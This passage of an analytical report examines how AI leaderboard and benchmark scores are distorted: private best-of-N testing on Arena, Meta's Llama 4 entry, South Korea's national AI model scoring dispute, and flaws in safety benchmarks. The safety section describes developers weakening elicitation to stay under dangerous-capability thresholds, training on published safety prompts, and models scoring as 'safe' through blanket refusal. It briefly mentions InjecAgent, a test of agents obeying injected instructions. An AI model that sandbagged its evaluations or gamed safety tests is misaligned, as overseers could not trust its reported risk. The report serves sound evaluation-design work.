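Singh and colleagues measured the possible benefit of training on Arena data by training three copies of a small Cohere model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mix. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena, with OpenAI's GPT-4o judging each answer against one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and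 65.9%, respectively.

The researchers concluded that the gains were specific to Arena. The MMLU scores are weak evidence for that, because practice at answering visitors' questions could make a model better at conversation in general without improving its multiple-choice answers. A conversation test with questions from another source would have been more informative.

### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed most of the findings. Some of its objections hold, and others depend on what a private test is supposed to show.

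An early version of the paper said that private testing could add 100 points or more. LMArena replied that this figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. LMArena's own simulation, using real votes and 50 identical versions, gave a gain of about 11 points after 3,000 votes. LMArena is right about this, since the calculation used earlier gives a similar gain of about 14 points (6.3 × 2.25). The paper's main text now gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions, although a summary box still gives 100 points for ten.

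Even the 50-point gain would require scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, so most of the gain must come from real differences between versions. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the simulation, makes the same distinction and adds that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is fair for the real part of the gain, but an 11-point gain from luck is still worth having, since the two identical copies were only 17 points apart and four models ranked between them.

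LMArena said that the uncertainty ranges of the identical copies' two scores overlapped, so the difference was within statistical noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because best-of-N selection exploits noise. A developer that publishes the higher of two scores benefits even if they differ only by chance.

LMArena said that the inflation soon disappears because visitors keep voting after a model's release. How quickly it disappears depends on whether LMArena keeps counting the old votes. Suppose the highest-rated of 27 equally good versions has 2,000 private votes and a rating inflated by about 15.5 points. If LMArena adds 2,000 new votes and averages them all, almost 8 points of inflation remain. If it counts only the new votes, the expected inflation is zero.

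LMArena said that open models accounted for 40.9% of the leaderboard's activity, compared with 8.8% in the paper. Most of this gap comes from definitions, because the paper's figure covers only fully open-source models. With open-weight models included, Singh and colleagues' estimates come to 38.6%.

In reply to claims of unequal treatment, LMArena said that any developer could submit as many versions as its systems could handle, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine such models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But in the same reply it promised to "explicitly state" that every developer could test several versions, which suggests that the old policy hadn't made this clear. Even if every developer is allowed to test several versions, a university with only one model can't pick the best of several.

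Singh and colleagues report a 112% gain from training on Arena data, which is the relative increase in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena correctly objected that this was measured on ArenaHard, which uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The result can't be converted into a gain on the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that correlation is for models in general and may not hold for a model trained on questions from the same source.

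LMArena first responded on X that it published scores only for models that developers released, so nobody could just report their highest test result. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, replied that this missed the most interesting problem, which is that a developer can still use the private scores to decide which version to release.

### What Arena changed, and what it became

Arena has since adopted some of Singh and colleagues' recommendations. The next table compares the recommendations with Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

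| Recommendation | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | No. Arena gives private scores to the developer, which can also withdraw an unreleased model |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, subject to Arena's capacity |
| Retire open and closed models in equal proportion | No such rule |
| Choose pairings that reduce uncertainty fastest | Partly. Public models usually have equal chances, with more contests for new and leading ones |
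| List every retired model | Yes |

Since September 2025, Arena has labelled the scores of anonymously tested models "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the release. The policy doesn't specify whether the earlier votes still count once the label is removed, but Arena can leave them out. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2026 Arena recalculated the ratings of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards, using only votes from 1 July onwards. A change in July 2025 gave more weight to models with fewer contests and widened the uncertainty ranges, so more models now share a rank.

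Over the same period, Arena became a large business. It raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and another $200 million in October at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June. If the developers Arena ranks are among the buyers, a strict limit on private tests would restrict its own customers. A government that used the ranking to award compute would need to know who pays Arena and for what, although none of this shows that money has influenced any rating.

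### Llama 4: ranking one model and releasing another

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. A version of its Maverick model named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" took second place on Chatbot Arena with a rating of 1,417. The version that people could download, which was a different model, later came 32nd, according to Skila AI.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and said it would change its rules.

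Luck can't explain most of a 30-place fall. Even with only 1,200 votes per version, picking the top scorer from 27 equally good versions would add about 20 points by luck, and in Cohere's test a 17-point gap contained only four other models. Voters probably preferred the experimental version, so fresh votes on it would have confirmed its high rating. Only testing the released version could have revealed the problem.

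Arena's current rules require a developer that wants an early score to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can test the public version.

Meta's staff have given different accounts of Llama 4's wider benchmark results. Others had trouble reproducing the results, which Ahmad Al-Dahle of Meta attributed to differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had lost confidence in everyone involved.

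LeCun was leaving to start his own company and criticised Meta's management in the same interview, so he wasn't neutral. But his account fits what happened on Chatbot Arena. Using a different model for each benchmark is also a form of best-of-N selection. If a developer has five versions of a model and reports the best score on each of ten tests, there may be no single version that achieved all ten scores.

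### When readers can allow for hidden attempts

An investor who knows that developers publish only their best results can adjust every score downward. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) examines when this works by comparing the highest results from a larger set with the same number of results chosen at random. If the errors follow a normal distribution and readers know the size of the larger set, the selected results are more informative than the random ones.

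In the example with 27 equal versions, the top score is on average 20 points too high, but its standard deviation is only about 5 points, compared with 10 for one version tested once. A reader who knows there were 27 versions can therefore subtract 20 from the published score and get a better estimate than a single test of one version would give.

The correction works only if readers know how many versions each developer tested. A published rating of 1,420 corresponds to an estimated true level of 1,420 if the developer tested one version, about 1,408 if it tested five and 1,400 if it tested 27. If half of all developers test one version and half test 27, a reader who can't tell which is which might subtract 10 points from every rating. This would underrate the developers that tested one version by 10 points and overrate the rest by the same amount.

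Honest developers then have a reason to test many versions too. If investors come to expect 27 versions and subtract 20 points, a developer with a true rating of 1,400 that tests only once will appear to have a rating of 1,380. It has to test 27 versions to be credited with 1,400. All the developers spend more on testing, and those without access to private tests fall behind.

Readers also need to know how much the versions differed. If the versions' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, luck accounts for only about 9 points of the top score, so subtracting 20 points would penalise a developer for finding a better model. A rule that awards compute directly by score does not correct for luck unless the organiser adds a correction.

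### Registering entries and retesting the winner

An organiser can make hidden attempts visible by registering each entry before testing it. The register would record the developer, the date, the settings and a digital fingerprint of the model. Each entry would stay on the register even if the developer withdrew the model or the test went badly. Mandatory registration might drive customers away from a commercial leaderboard, but an organiser that is giving away compute can make it a condition of entry.

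A register covers only the tests that the organiser runs. If the questions are public, a developer can test a hundred versions on its own computers and register one. If the questions are private, the developer can still compare versions on its own test data, but this does much less harm, because a version that scored well by luck on the developer's questions is no more likely than the others to be lucky on the organiser's.

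Publishing all 27 scores would go further, letting a reader estimate the versions' average level to within about 2 points and see how much they differed. Requiring developers to publish every result would also expose unfavourable safety results they preferred to leave out.

LMArena publishes scores only for released models, on the grounds that people can use those models and check the results. An organiser could address this concern by publishing the scores of unreleased models under code names after the award, clearly separated from the ranking.

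Retesting on new data removes the inflation that comes from picking a lucky score, even if nobody knows how many attempts each team made. Each team names one final version, and the organiser tests it on fresh questions or collects fresh votes. The new score has to replace the old one, since averaging the two would keep part of the inflation. The organiser should also retest every team near the cutoff. If it retested only the winner, that team's score would probably fall while the runner-up kept its own inflated score.

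With 3,000 fresh votes for each finalist, the difference between two ratings has a standard error of about 9 points, so finalists less than about 18 points apart would share a tie band. A retest doesn't remove the advantage of a version tuned to please voters, so the organiser also needs to check that the winner is the model the team will release or build on.

If there is no time for a retest, the organiser can correct the top score using the registered results, which show how much a team's scores vary and so how much of that variation is real. In the earlier example, 80% was real, so if the top version scored 45 points above the team's average, the organiser would credit it with 80% of that lead, or 36 points.

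This correction depends on estimating how much of the variation was real, which the organiser could hardly do with three versions instead of 27. A team could also reduce the correction by registering deliberately bad versions, which would make the real differences look larger. A retest is harder to manipulate, and for a handful of finalists it takes few resources compared with the compute at stake.

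## Turning scores into a funding decision: South Korea's national AI model project

Even when scores are accurate, who receives compute also depends on how the organiser converts each result into points, weights the parts and adds them together. South Korea's national AI model project is a useful case because the government eventually published every team's scores in one round, so anyone can repeat the calculation under different rules.

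The Ministry of Science and ICT launched the project in June 2025. It aimed for a Korean model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, NC AI, SK Telecom, LG AI Research and the startup Upstage. It planned to eliminate teams in stages until two remained.

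After the second round, the ministry said it would raise the surviving teams' GPU support from about 768 Nvidia B200 chips to about 1,000 (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*).

### Round one: targets that the teams chose

The ministry announced the first results in January 2026. It used the project's 40–35–25 split between benchmarks, experts and users, with panels of ten experts and 49 experienced AI users. The news site Digital Today described three parts of the benchmark score:

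- A test by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a state body, was worth 10 points. It covered mathematics, knowledge, long texts, reliability and safety.
- Thirteen widely used international benchmarks were worth 20 points.
- Five further benchmarks were worth 10 points. On these, the ministry compared each team's model with a leading foreign model that the team had set as its target.

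LG and Upstage both received full marks on the last part. At the press briefing, Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said some teams had reached 100% or more of their target's performance, according to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026).

Letting teams set their own targets can penalise those that aim higher. Suppose two models both score 60, but one team's target scores 60 and the other's scores 75. If points are proportional to the share of the target's score that a model reaches, the first team gets 10 points and the second gets 8. A common target would avoid this. The ministry dropped the comparison in round two.

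LG came first with 90.2 points out of 100, against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. NC AI came last and left the competition. The ministry had planned to remove only one team, but it also removed Naver Cloud, whose score was high enough to advance.

### Why Naver Cloud left, and how Motif joined

Naver Cloud failed a gate, a pass-or-fail condition that does not count toward a team's rank. The project required an independent model, meaning one the team had designed and trained itself. Teams could use open-source software, but they had to train the model's weights (parameters) from scratch.

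Naver's model used encoders, components that turn video and sound into a form the rest of the model can process. Naver wrote in its technical report that it had taken the encoders' weights from an existing open model. Ryu said that developers commonly used outside encoders, and that the problem was that Naver had used the weights frozen, without further training.

Naver later explained that it had encoders of its own and that the borrowed ones were a small part of the model. The ministry had finished its evaluation by then and didn't consider the explanation. Naver accepted the decision and chose not to reapply.

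The principle was clear enough, but how it applied to encoders was less clear. Ryu said that Naver hadn't asked about them in advance, and promised more specific standards for the next round, including scores based on how much of the training a team did itself. An organiser could reduce the risk of a late surprise by asking entrants to list every borrowed component before testing begins, though in this case the information was in Naver's own report.

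Only three teams were left instead of four, so the ministry reopened the vacant place to any capable company. Digital Today's *Additional call for Dokpamoh project receives applications* names two applicants, Motif Technologies and Trillion Labs ("Dokpamoh" is the project's Korean abbreviation). Motif won the place. It had failed to make the original five, according to Digital Today's *Govt launches repechage for sovereign AI foundation model project after first review*.

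The ministry promised the newcomer the same total development time and the same number of GPUs as the others. Critics objected that the ministry had changed its rules during the competition.

### Round two: first on the index, last overall

For the second round, in August 2026, the ministry replaced the international benchmarks with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, worth 25 points. It raised the NIA test to 15 points and added 185 members of the public to the user test. The next table gives the results from *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round* (Kim, 2026).

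| Team | Index (25) | NIA test (15) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 8.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 9.4 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 7.8 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 11.9 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif led the index with 47.4, ahead of Upstage with 37.4, SK Telecom with 35.0 and LG with 31.0. The ministry divided these scores by four to get points out of 25, which put Motif 4.1 points ahead of LG. But Motif trailed LG by 0.1 points on the NIA test, 2.4 with the experts and 4.8 with the users. It finished 3.2 points behind LG overall and was eliminated.

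The index and the other parts measured different things. The index combines nine evaluations, with the most weight on tasks for AI agents. The NIA test included Korean language and safety. The experts spent about five days reading documents and questioning the teams. Of the 35 points they could award, 15 were for each project's expected wider benefits and the team's plans to contribute.

Motif may therefore have had the strongest model on the index without being the best choice for the project. Outsiders can check how easily another reasonable scoring rule would have eliminated a different competitor.

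### How much weight the benchmarks would have needed

Motif received 24.6 of the 40 benchmark points, or 61.5%, and 41.2 of the other 60, or 68.7%. LG received 51.5% and 80.7%. If benchmarks make up a share w of the total and the other parts keep their proportions, Motif beats LG when:

**0.615w + 0.687(1 − w) > 0.515w + 0.807(1 − w)**

Motif led LG by 0.10 on benchmarks and trailed it by 0.12 on everything else, so the two would have tied if the weight on benchmarks, w, had been 0.12/0.22, or about 55%. Above that weight, LG would have come last. Motif would have passed SK Telecom at about 67% and Upstage at about 68%.

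The ministry gave the benchmarks a combined weight of 40%, and a modest change to that weight wouldn't have saved Motif. The result is more sensitive to the weight of the index alone, because the teams' NIA test scores were so close. Motif would pass LG if the index made up about 37% of the total, instead of the official 25%, and would come first at about 47%.

### How the conversion into points matters

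A part's stated weight can differ greatly from its influence on the ranking. The expert review was worth 35 points, but the four teams' scores on it differed by only 2.4. Their scores differed by 4.1 points on the index and 5.0 on the user tests, though each was worth only 25. The experts had less influence than their weight suggests because they tended to give every team around 80% of the available points.

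The Korea Times' *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* reported Motif's complaint that the ministry had shrunk a 16-point gap between Motif's and LG's index scores to about four points. The gap shrank because the ministry divided the index scores by four. Full marks required an index score of 100, but even Motif's model, then the tenth-best in the world, scored only 47.

If the ministry had set a lower score as full marks, anywhere between 47.4 (Motif's own score) and about 56, and changed nothing else, Motif would have finished ahead of LG. The table below shows the results under this and several other rules.

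| Rule | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif | Last place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 | Motif |
| Index only: highest team gets 25 | 80.3 | 80.2 | 77.6 | 78.9 | LG |
| Index only: highest gets 25, lowest gets 0 | 67.9 | 70.3 | 61.2 | 78.9 | LG |
| Every part: highest gets full marks | 93.2 | 92.8 | 90.4 | 89.8 | Motif |
| Every part: highest gets full marks, lowest gets 0 | 78.2 | 71.8 | 61.1 | 25.0 | Motif |
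| No public test (out of 90) | 63.1 | 62.6 | 61.4 | 60.1 | Motif |
| No user tests (out of 75) | 51.5 | 51.8 | 50.1 | 51.7 | LG |

In the third row, a team's index points are 25 × (score − 31) / (47.4 − 31). Upstage, for example, gets 25 × 6.4/16.4, or 9.8. Motif moves from last place to first by a wide margin, and LG becomes the team that would be eliminated.

That rule is hard to defend because it widens the score gaps only on the index, the part where Motif did best. If the gaps on every part are widened in the same way, Motif comes last again, because it scored lowest on the other three parts and loses more there than it gains on the index.

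Stretching also makes the result depend on who else enters. If a fifth team had scored 10 on the index, LG's index points under the third rule would have risen from 0 to 14 and Upstage's from 9.8 to 18.3. Motif's lead over Upstage would have shrunk from 8.6 points to 0.1, although neither model had changed.

Among the official-style rules, the gap is narrowest when the highest-scoring team gets full marks on each part, but Motif still finishes last, 0.6 points behind LG. Motif is therefore eliminated under all the more even-handed rules in the table, though sometimes by a small margin, and this result depends heavily on the user tests.

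### Small panels and visible names

In the user tests, people tried a website built by each team and rated it from 1 to 5. Both panels gave Motif an average of about 2.8 and LG about 3.8. Without the public test, Motif would still have come last, as Ryu said when he announced the result. But with both user tests removed, LG would have come last and Motif would have been 0.1 points behind first place.

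Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between LG and Motif in user ratings. The teams' published totals don't show how much individual ratings varied, so this estimate assumes that the difference between one person's ratings of the two has a standard deviation of 1.2. With 49 AI users and 185 members of the public, the standard error of the combined gap is then about 0.5 points out of 25, compared with an actual gap of 4.8.

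The expert panel was much smaller. The ministry dropped the highest and lowest scores and averaged the other eight. If the gap between one expert's scores for two teams is typically 3 points away from the average gap, the standard error of the average gap is 3/√8, or about 1.1 points. With the user panels' error included, the standard error of the difference between two teams' totals is roughly 1.2 points, not counting any chance variation in the benchmarks.

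On these assumptions, Motif's 3.2-point deficit is probably not due to luck. But the top three teams were within 1.6 points of each other, and LG was 0.9 points behind Upstage. These three would probably belong in one tie band, and one of them has to be eliminated in round three.

The users who tested the models knew which company had made each one, and Motif argued that they might favour familiar names. A larger panel wouldn't correct that bias if most of them shared it. The ministry had shown the names since round one because, it said, people could identify a model by questioning it.

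Visible company names would have changed the outcome only if they had a large effect on the ratings. One rating point across both panels is worth 5 points of the total, so Motif's 3.2-point deficit to LG equals 0.64 of a rating point. The names would have had to account for about two thirds of the gap between the two companies' ratings. Nobody has measured the effect. Upstage, another startup, did almost as well as the large companies, which is some evidence against such an effect, although Upstage was better known than Motif.

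The websites may matter as much as the names. Park Seung-hee, of the software company Nara Knowledge Information, said usability also depends on the interface and external tools, and proposed recording the exact version and system tested (Seo, 2026, *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, iNews24). A small research company could have a strong model and a poor website. Whether the website should count against it depends on whether the government is funding a model or a service.

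The ministry could measure the effect of names with little extra effort by hiding them from a random half of the testers. With about 92 members of the public in each half, and the same assumption about ratings, the standard error would be about 0.18 of a rating point, so an effect of 0.64 would be easy to detect.

### A company that sells training data

Some of Motif's rivals questioned its lead on the index. AfterQuery, an American company, finds weaknesses in a model's benchmark performance and sells data and training methods to fix them. It announced on LinkedIn that it had been the "sole data partner" for Motif 3, iNews24's Seo (2026) reported in *'독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변*.

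The announcement highlighted Motif's results on four benchmarks. Two of them, τ³-Banking (a banking task) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (a test of command-line work), were part of the index at the time. A third had been part of it earlier.

AfterQuery approached teams in the competition around the time of a machine-learning conference in July 2026. People in the industry said the company offered to raise scores on particular benchmarks, according to Seo's (2026) iNews24 article, *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토*. When one supplier makes the same offer to every competitor, a team that declines may worry that the others will accept.

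Lim Jung-hwan, Motif's chief executive, denied that the company had bought the data to target benchmarks. He said AfterQuery sold data on many kinds of agent tasks, a generally useful agent needed to be able to do them, and scores rose because the agent had improved. This is plausible, since practice on realistic banking tasks could improve a model's work for customers as well as its score on a banking benchmark.

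The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate. The company found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting, and Ryu said the controversy hadn't affected the evaluation, according to Money Today's *'National Representative AI' Selection Competition 'Dokpamo', Major Overhaul Next Year?* (2026).

Critics in the industry replied that Artificial Analysis sees only a model's answers, which can't establish what data the model was trained on. Their objection is stronger for targeted training than for memorisation. A model that has memorised answers may repeat them or fail when the wording changes, but one trained on thousands of similar tasks solves the benchmark's tasks in the normal way, so its answers look no different from those of a model without that training.

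Motif's other results don't settle the matter either. It came last on the NIA test, but by only 0.1 points, and that test covered Korean, while the index covers only English text. It also did well on parts of the index that AfterQuery hadn't advertised, such as a test of professional work and a set of very hard academic questions.

A rival team wanted Motif to publish its scores from before and after the collaboration, according to ZDNet Korea's *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수…참여 업체들 "이젠 모티프가 답할 차례"* (2026). Those scores would show how many points the data had added, but not how many of those points came from a better agent. Another person in the industry pointed out that SK Telecom had openly included a data company in its team. The rules could require similar openness from every team, with each listing its data suppliers and the benchmarks their products resemble.

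Although Motif lost, any targeted training it did would still affect how seriously to take its complaint about the scoring. If the highest index score had earned 25 points and the other parts had stayed the same, Motif would have beaten LG by 1.3 points. That lead would disappear if about 3.6 of Motif's 47.4 index points came from training that didn't improve the model more generally.

The conversion rule also determines how much such data is worth to a team. Under the official rule, one more point on the index adds 0.25 to the total. If the rule instead stretched the index so that the lowest team got 0 and the highest 25, one more point would add about 1.5 for a team in the middle, six times as much. Points near a cutoff are already more valuable, so the stretched rule would give teams a strong reason to buy whatever raised the index.

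### The ministry's defence

The ministry had discussed the criteria with all four teams and announced the final version before testing, and no team had objected. It said it had raised the maximum experts could award for usability and wider benefits from 10 points to 15 because it wanted models people could use in practice. Officials also said that the index was sensitive to which benchmarks it included, and that the NIA test was a better check on Korean, safety and reliability, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026).

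Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, defended the narrowed gap in a column, *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가* (2026). He argued that nobody knows exactly what a difference in index points means, so the ministry was right to limit its effect. If the index alone had decided the result, he wrote, every team would have concentrated on it, and public money would have gone towards climbing a private American company's leaderboard.

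His second argument is stronger than his first. Uncertainty about what an index point means is a reason to treat it carefully, but not a reason to divide by four rather than two. The same uncertainty applies to points from experts and users. Lee himself criticised the expert review, in which ten people decided 35 points and outsiders couldn't reproduce their reasoning.

He also criticised the ministry for announcing fixed weights for an index whose operator says it regularly changes the tests and weights to stop developers from targeting them. But fixed weights are fairer in one respect, since an organiser who can change them after seeing the models can choose the winner. One compromise is to announce the weights and conversion rule early and keep the specific tests secret.

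The ministry released the scores in stages. On 18 August it gave only averages and the gaps between the highest and lowest teams. Two days later it named the leader in each part. It said it had held back because publicity after round one had raised the leaders' reputations by more than their scores justified and risked stigmatising the others, according to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026). It published the full scores on 27 August, after Motif formally objected and the other teams agreed.

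The concern about reputations was reasonable, since investors may read a 2-point difference as a large one. But the most important fact for judging the decision was that LG would have come last without the user tests, and outsiders could not calculate this from the figures available before 27 August.

Motif asked for a reassessment and more information about the criteria, but said it wouldn't return for round three whatever the outcome. A ministry official said the review would focus on whether the procedure had been improper (Seo, 2026, *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*, iNews24), which left little room for an argument about scaling.

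On 10 September the National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), which helps run the project, told Motif that it had dismissed the appeal. ZDNet Korea's *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명* (2026) reports that the notice gave no specific reasons and that the ministry said it would explain them to Motif separately. Dismissing the appeal was defensible because the teams had accepted the rules beforehand, but a published explanation would have helped the remaining teams as well as Motif.

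### Choosing the rules for round three

LG, SK Telecom and Upstage have until the end of January 2027 to improve their models, and the ministry plans to finish the evaluation in mid-February. ZDNet Korea's *독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토* (2026) reported on 3 November that the ministry was discussing with the teams whether to hide company and model names in the user test. One person in the industry said the talks were moving towards hiding them.

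NIPA head Park Yun-kyu said on 26 November that the agency was trying to find criteria every team could accept. Officials said they had settled the general framework, with a more thorough expert review and a fairer user test, but didn't confirm that they would hide the names, according to ZDNet Korea's *박윤규 NIPA 원장 "독파모 평가 지적사항 해소 방안 논의 중"* (2026).

Hiding the companies' names would help even if some testers guessed correctly, because the others would still judge without knowing who made each model. The organiser could also ask testers afterwards which company they thought had made each model, and check whether those who guessed correctly rated it differently. Putting every model on a plain website with the same design would remove another clue to its maker and reduce the advantage of companies with more web designers.

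Some of the remaining teams also want benchmarks to count for less. That would reduce the reward for targeted training, but another participant warned that it would give more weight to an expert review whose standards were already unclear. Lee Seung-hyun suggested using an external index as a pass mark or giving it a weight of no more than 20–30%. Lee also suggested replacing impressions of usability with measurements such as response time and cost. Companies can optimise for these measurements too, though a faster and cheaper model is useful in itself.

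Changing the weights now could change which team ranks last. On the round-two scores, LG is last of the three remaining teams, but Upstage would be last if the benchmark weight fell below about 28% and the other parts kept their proportions. The teams know these scores and are helping to set the rules, so each can estimate which weights would suit it. Their new models may score differently, but the ministry would be in a stronger position if it chose the weights itself, justified them by the project's purpose and then kept them.

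The value of winning is also uncertain. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry plans a separate 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) programme for frontier models, the most capable kind, from March 2027. The ministry is considering incentives for the two finalists to join. If reaching the final two also improves a team's chances of getting that money, a few points in February could be worth far more than the GPUs originally on offer.

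## Rewarding or restricting developers on safety scores

Safety had little influence on the Korean ranking, where it was one of several topics in a state test worth 15 of the 100 points. An organiser might want to give safety more weight, or withhold compute from developers whose models are dangerous. Both plans rely on test scores. Developers gain by pushing their scores up if high safety scores are rewarded, but by keeping them down if high scores for dangerous capabilities bring restrictions.

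### Fitting the prompts, or testing half-heartedly

Many safety benchmarks measure how often a model complies with harmful requests. Suppose a model complies with 50 of a test's 1,000 published requests, for a safety score of 95%. The developer then trains the model on refusals to 40 of those 50 requests. The score rises to 99%, but the model may still comply with about 5% of the harmful requests it hasn't seen.

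Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model could do for someone who wants to cause harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), some developers have published frameworks naming capabilities that would be intolerably risky without enough safeguards. One such capability is helping people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. The test results help determine whether a model is released.

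Those results depend on elicitation, the effort put into drawing out a model's best performance. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses the term for gains from better prompts, tools and scaffolds, the programs that let a model work through a task in steps. The results also depend on how many attempts the model gets. Suppose restrictions apply to any model that can solve half of a set of hacking tasks, and a model has a 10% chance of solving each task on each attempt. It solves 10% of the tasks with one attempt at each and 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) with ten independent attempts. The developer can stay below the limit by allowing one attempt, although an attacker could make ten.

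Weak elicitation needn't be deliberate. Thorough testing takes staff time and compute, and a developer has little commercial reason to pay for a result that would delay its product.

A fresh test set exposes only the first kind of distortion. On newly written requests, the safety score would fall from 99% back to about 95%, but on newly written hacking tasks, the model would still solve 10% if the developer still allowed one attempt. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that developers justify releases partly by citing upper limits on a model's risk. A low score supports such a limit only if the testers tried hard to get a high score.

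### Why safety is harder to rank than skill

A model that solves 90% of programming problems is useful, but a few safety failures can outweigh thousands of good answers. Suppose model A mishandles 20 of 1,000 requests, each causing 1 unit of harm, and model B mishandles two, each causing 100 units. B scores higher, 99.8% to 98%, but does ten times as much harm.

Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a model fails on one request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance of finding no failure, but a service that handles ten million requests a day would have about 1,000 failures in that time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the organiser would need about 30,000 requests in a row without a failure. Attackers can also keep trying. If an attack works 1% of the time, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at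 least once.

A model can raise some safety scores by treating everything as dangerous. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found this problem in R-Judge, a benchmark of 571 records of AI agents at work. The model labels each record safe or unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines precision, the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records it catches:

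**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on the safe records and its accuracy on the unsafe ones, gives a model that always answers "unsafe" 0.5, the same as random guessing.

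A model can also appear safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful multi-step tasks, and its main score depends on how much of each task the agent completes, so a model that tries and fails can score the same as one that refuses. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared across three benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm safety score and the second-worst score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. On R-Judge, it correctly judged only 4% of the harmless records to be safe. An organiser can reduce both problems by including harmless tasks of similar difficulty and marking refusals and failures on them as wrong.

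The choice of benchmark could also decide who wins. GPT-4.1-nano ranked first of the 18 on InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, but 13th on AgentHarm. Both rankings could be right, since the two tests cover different dangers. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks and argues that many use the same name for measures they calculate differently.

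### Safety scores that follow capability

Some safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave that name to the practice of presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. They tested how easily it could happen in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the scores on a common scale.
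2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of these scores along which the models differed most. It captured about 71% of the variation, and each model's position on it became its capability score.
3. For each safety benchmark, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' safety ranking and their capability ranking. Identical orders give 100%, opposite orders give −100%, and unrelated orders give about zero.

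| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors' preferences | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions about people | 33.2% |
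| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Stereotyping when the facts are unclear | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Unethical conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Resisting the urge to repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The first four benchmarks in the table correlate more strongly than that with general capability. More capable models tended to do worse on the last three. With only 26 models, small differences between these figures mean little.

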